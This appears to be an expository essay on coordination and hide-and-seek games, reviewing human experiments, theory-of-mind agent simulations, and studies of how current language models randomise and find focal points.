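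The hiders' mistake was also missing from the most similar games in this experiment, which had four boxes, three of them identical, with the odd one out in the second or third position. Hiders chose the central ordinary box 48 times out of 185, close to the 46 expected by chance. In *On the Salience-Based Level-k Model*, Wolff (2017) used four different measures of which labels stand out, and found that Crawford and Iriberri's model didn't explain behaviour with any of them. People clearly respond to labels, and respond differently when they want to match than when they want to differ, but they probably don't use level-k reasoning from one common starting point.

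### Focal points in words and pictures

Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, studied matching games whose options had everyday labels, like the heads and tails in Schelling's experiment. One difficulty is that people may match without trying to. If most people like the same flower, two of them will often name it even if neither cares what the other says.

Later experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with around 50 people in each city, used three different instructions to separate liking an answer from coordinating on it. Some participants just picked an answer to a multiple-choice question, some guessed what another participant would choose, and others tried to choose the same answer as a partner who was also trying to match. If people match more often under the last instruction than under the first, the preference for matching must have changed what they chose.

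Guessing and coordinating can also lead to different answers. In an Amsterdam experiment, people who picked an option for themselves or guessed someone else's pick tended towards extreme options, such as the largest or smallest. People who tried to coordinate chose a different kind of option and matched more often. A guesser predicts a choice someone has already made, while a coordinator looks for an answer that each partner can expect the other to look for.

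In *Using Visual Salience in Empirical Game Theory*, Li and Camerer (2019) asked people to choose locations in images, and used an algorithm based on neuroscience to predict which parts would catch the eye. Players who wanted to match succeeded more often when a few places in the image stood out strongly (correlation 0.64).

The same algorithm helped explain hide-and-seek. If both players chose at random, the seeker would win 7 percent of the time, according to IGIER, a research institute at Bocconi University. Seekers won 9 percent of the time because both sides were drawn to places that stood out. In relative terms, this advantage is about the same as that of the seekers who won 32 percent of the time instead of 25. Stronger focal points therefore help two players who want to match, but in hide-and-seek they help the seeker and hurt the hider.

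### When thinking about the other player's thinking pays off

Psychologists call reasoning about what others believe and want *theory of mind*. It can have several levels, as when one player thinks about what another thinks about her. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) used simulated agents to study how much each additional level helps in four competitive games. *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) simulated trading, where agents have both shared and opposed interests. The first level led to better trades and the second helped further, but higher levels added progressively less. The paper reports the same pattern in the more abstract games.

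This pattern changes when agents prefer to match each other's actions. Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, simulated agents at levels 0 to 4. A level-0 agent tracks how often its opponent has chosen each action. A level-1 agent assumes it faces a level-0 agent and works out what that agent has learned from watching it. Agents at level 2 and above must also learn which lower level they face. Every possible pair played 500 series of hide-and-seek and 500 of the battle of the sexes, and the researchers compared total payoffs after 512 rounds.

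In hide-and-seek, the agent with the higher level always won more than its opponent. Unlike ordinary level-k players, these agents learned their opponent's level, but this took time, and agents won less when they were more levels above their opponent.

In the battle of the sexes, pairs of level-0 agents and pairs of level-1 agents failed to coordinate, while agents at different levels did well together. Level-1 agents got the highest payoffs when their partners were more sophisticated than they were, as one might expect in a game where being easy to predict is an advantage. Going beyond level 2 brought no benefit.

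Two level-2 agents also coordinated, although each could only conclude that its partner was at level 0 or level 1. In the simulations, the agents ran the same program, but their histories led one to believe its partner was at level 0 and the other to believe its partner was at level 1. They therefore behaved like agents at different levels.

Devaine and colleagues then simulated evolving populations in which more successful types became more common. In hide-and-seek, only level-4 agents, the highest level available, survived. In the battle of the sexes, the population settled into a stable mixture of levels 1 and 2. The researchers suggest that human ancestors who often needed to coordinate would have gained little from deeper reasoning, even if it had no biological disadvantage.

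### People against artificial opponents

In *The Social Bayesian Brain*, Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) had people play against some of these agents. They analysed 26 participants, who each had just over a second per round to choose between two options. In one version, participants believed they were the seekers in a game of hide-and-seek with other people in the room, and chose whether to look behind a wall or a tree. In the other, they believed they were choosing between two slot machines. Both versions used the same opponents: level-0, level-1 and level-2 agents, and a random program that chose one option 65 percent of the time.

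After 60 rounds, participants averaged 1.79 more wins than losses in hide-and-seek and 1.28 more losses than wins at the slot machines. In hide-and-seek, they beat every opponent except the level-2 agent, with which they drew. At the slot machines, they beat the random program, drew with the level-0 agent and lost to the other two. They also tended to copy the opponent's last move and repeat their own, a habit that a program can learn to exploit. They switched more often when they thought they were playing people.

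The story made no difference against the random program, which had no beliefs to reason about. If people had merely tried harder at hide-and-seek, they should have done better against the random program too. This supports the conclusion that they did better by treating the opponent as someone with a mind.

The gain was small, however. A surplus of 1.79 wins in 60 rounds is a success rate of 51.5 percent, compared with 48.9 percent for the slot machines. Everyone played hide-and-seek before the slot machines, so tiredness may have contributed to the difference. Every participant was a matcher, so the experiment can't show whether thinking about an opponent's mind helps evaders as much.

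*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* reports that most people can adjust when an opponent becomes more or less sophisticated, though some do so much better than others. People can therefore notice how deeply an opponent reasons, which is one requirement for profiting from deeper reasoning.

### Language models that need to randomise

Language models choose words partly at random, so they might be good at mixing actions. Foster tested this in November 2026 with three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Stronger models might do better.

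Each model played Goeree and Holt's game against "another participant", in both roles and with different prizes. Each decision was made in a new conversation, and no money was paid. The actions had neutral names such as J and F, and Foster varied which name came first.

When the models played the matcher and reasoned before answering, they chose A in 95 to 99.7 percent of their answers with the large prize, compared with 96 percent for people. When they played the evader, none of the models chose A at the equilibrium rate once the matcher's prizes were unequal. For instance, GPT-6 Luna chose it 23 percent of the time with the largest prize, when the equilibrium rate was 12.5 percent.

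In the balanced version, the models appeared to choose each action half the time only because Foster had listed each action first equally often. As the matcher, Gemma 4 chose the first action listed in all 1,440 answers, and the commercial models did so in at least 348 of 360. An evader who knew the order of the list would have beaten them almost every time.

In the samples of reasoning that Foster read, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 always worked out the equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single action. In one answer, Gemma 4 wrote that it ought to be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

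Foster also gave the models a task with no opponent, in which the instructions stated the probability with which to choose each action. When the two probabilities were unequal, Claude Haiku and Gemini always chose the action with the higher probability, even when that probability was only two thirds. Foster then gave the models an optional tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between how often the models chose an action and the correct probability.

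| Model | Stated probabilities, no tool | Stated probabilities, with tool | Matching pennies, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 18.4 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 17.6 | 0.9 | 19.1 |

Perfect randomising would still produce errors of 1 to 2.5 points in samples of this size, so every model could carry out a stated strategy when it used the tool. In the game, however, several models often did not use it, and Gemma 4 did so in only 7 percent of its decisions when the matcher's prizes were unequal. An opponent who had studied earlier answers could earn 4 to 14 percent more than in equilibrium against four of the models, but could not reliably earn more against Claude Haiku or GPT-6 Luna.

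Showing the models their own past choices made them predictable in a new way. When told to choose each action half the time, five of the six models switched actions in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions, so an opponent could have predicted most of their choices by expecting a switch. Gemma 4 made 48 series of ten choices, and every series had exactly five of each action. Fair coin flips would produce that even split in only about 12 of 48 series.

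A designer who needs an unpredictable agent should therefore randomize its choices outside the model, as the ARMOR program did for the airport police, or at least require the model to use the random number. The same habits would not harm copies of the model in a coordination game if they see the same list.

### Language models looking for a focal point

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, 2026) gave more than 20 models the questions from Amsterdam and Nottingham. They asked each question 90 times under each instruction, with the answers in three orders. Their main results are for seven fairly old models with public weights, from the Llama 3, Qwen 2 and GPT-oss families, and may not apply to current models.

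The measure of coordination was the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of possible answers. Players who choose at random score about 1.

The models agreed with each other more than people did when the instruction was simply to pick an answer. The difference shrank when the task was to guess another player's answer or to coordinate. When trying to coordinate, the models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions and clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. Much of the models' agreement therefore comes from similar habits rather than from trying to match.

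Aharon and colleagues varied how much GPT-oss-120B reasoned and found that longer reasoning didn't help. The model often wrote elaborate arguments that ended in choosing the first answer on the list, which is a poor focal point when the other player sees the answers in a different order. Asking models for the answer that would stand out most to people also made little difference, but when asked for the most culturally relevant answer, they did as well as people or better. The models apparently had information about what people would find natural but didn't use it by default.

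The same researchers tested a game in which players want to match but disagree about how. Two players each decide, for every disk on a board, which of them should have it. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. A disk worth 10 is a battle of the sexes with a stake of 7 and an own-action preference of 5. If the other player is equally likely to claim or concede the disk, a prediction is worth only 1, because claiming a disk that the other player also claims scores just 2 less than conceding it.

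Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with choices that students had made in an earlier study. The smaller model, with 20 billion parameters, earned 28.5 on average, and the student earned 18.8. The larger model, with 120 billion, also earned 28.5, but the student earned 32.0. Since every disagreement lowers the combined earnings, the larger model must have disagreed with the student less often. Because the students' choices were recorded beforehand, the study shows how well the models coordinated with people, but not how people would respond to the models.

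There are fewer experiments on language models that want to differ. *Theory of Scene* compares how accurately agents predict when they need the same target and when they need different ones, but not how much the predictions are worth.

### How much a prediction would have been worth

None of these experiments let players buy a prediction both when they wanted to match and when they wanted to differ. But the table gives estimates of what a prediction would have been worth, based on the choices that Hargreaves Heap and colleagues recorded. The estimates assume that success is worth 1, that each player already knows how often people in the other role choose the odd one out, and that the other boxes are equally popular. If some of those boxes were more popular than others, the true values would be lower.

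| Player's aim | Four boxes | Eight boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Match a partner who also wants to match | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Differ from a partner who also wants to differ | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Find a hider | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Avoid a seeker | 0.24 | 0.11 |

In hide-and-seek with four boxes, a prediction is worth about three times as much to the seeker as to the hider. With eight boxes, it is worth about eight times as much. These ratios are close to the theoretical ratio of n − 1, where n is the number of boxes, which assumes that the other player chooses uniformly at random.

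Players who both want to match can usually guess each other's choice, because the odd one out is a focal point for both. So a prediction is worth far less to them than the 0.75 and 0.875 it would be worth against a random partner. With four boxes, it is worth no more to them than to players who both want to differ.

A direct test would have to remove the focal point. An experimenter could have a computer choose one of eight identical boxes at random, offer people £10 for matching its choice or for avoiding it, and ask how much they would pay to see the choice first. People who care only about their average winnings should pay up to £8.75 if they are rewarded for matching and up to £1.25 if they are rewarded for differing. With two boxes, they should pay up to £5 in either case.
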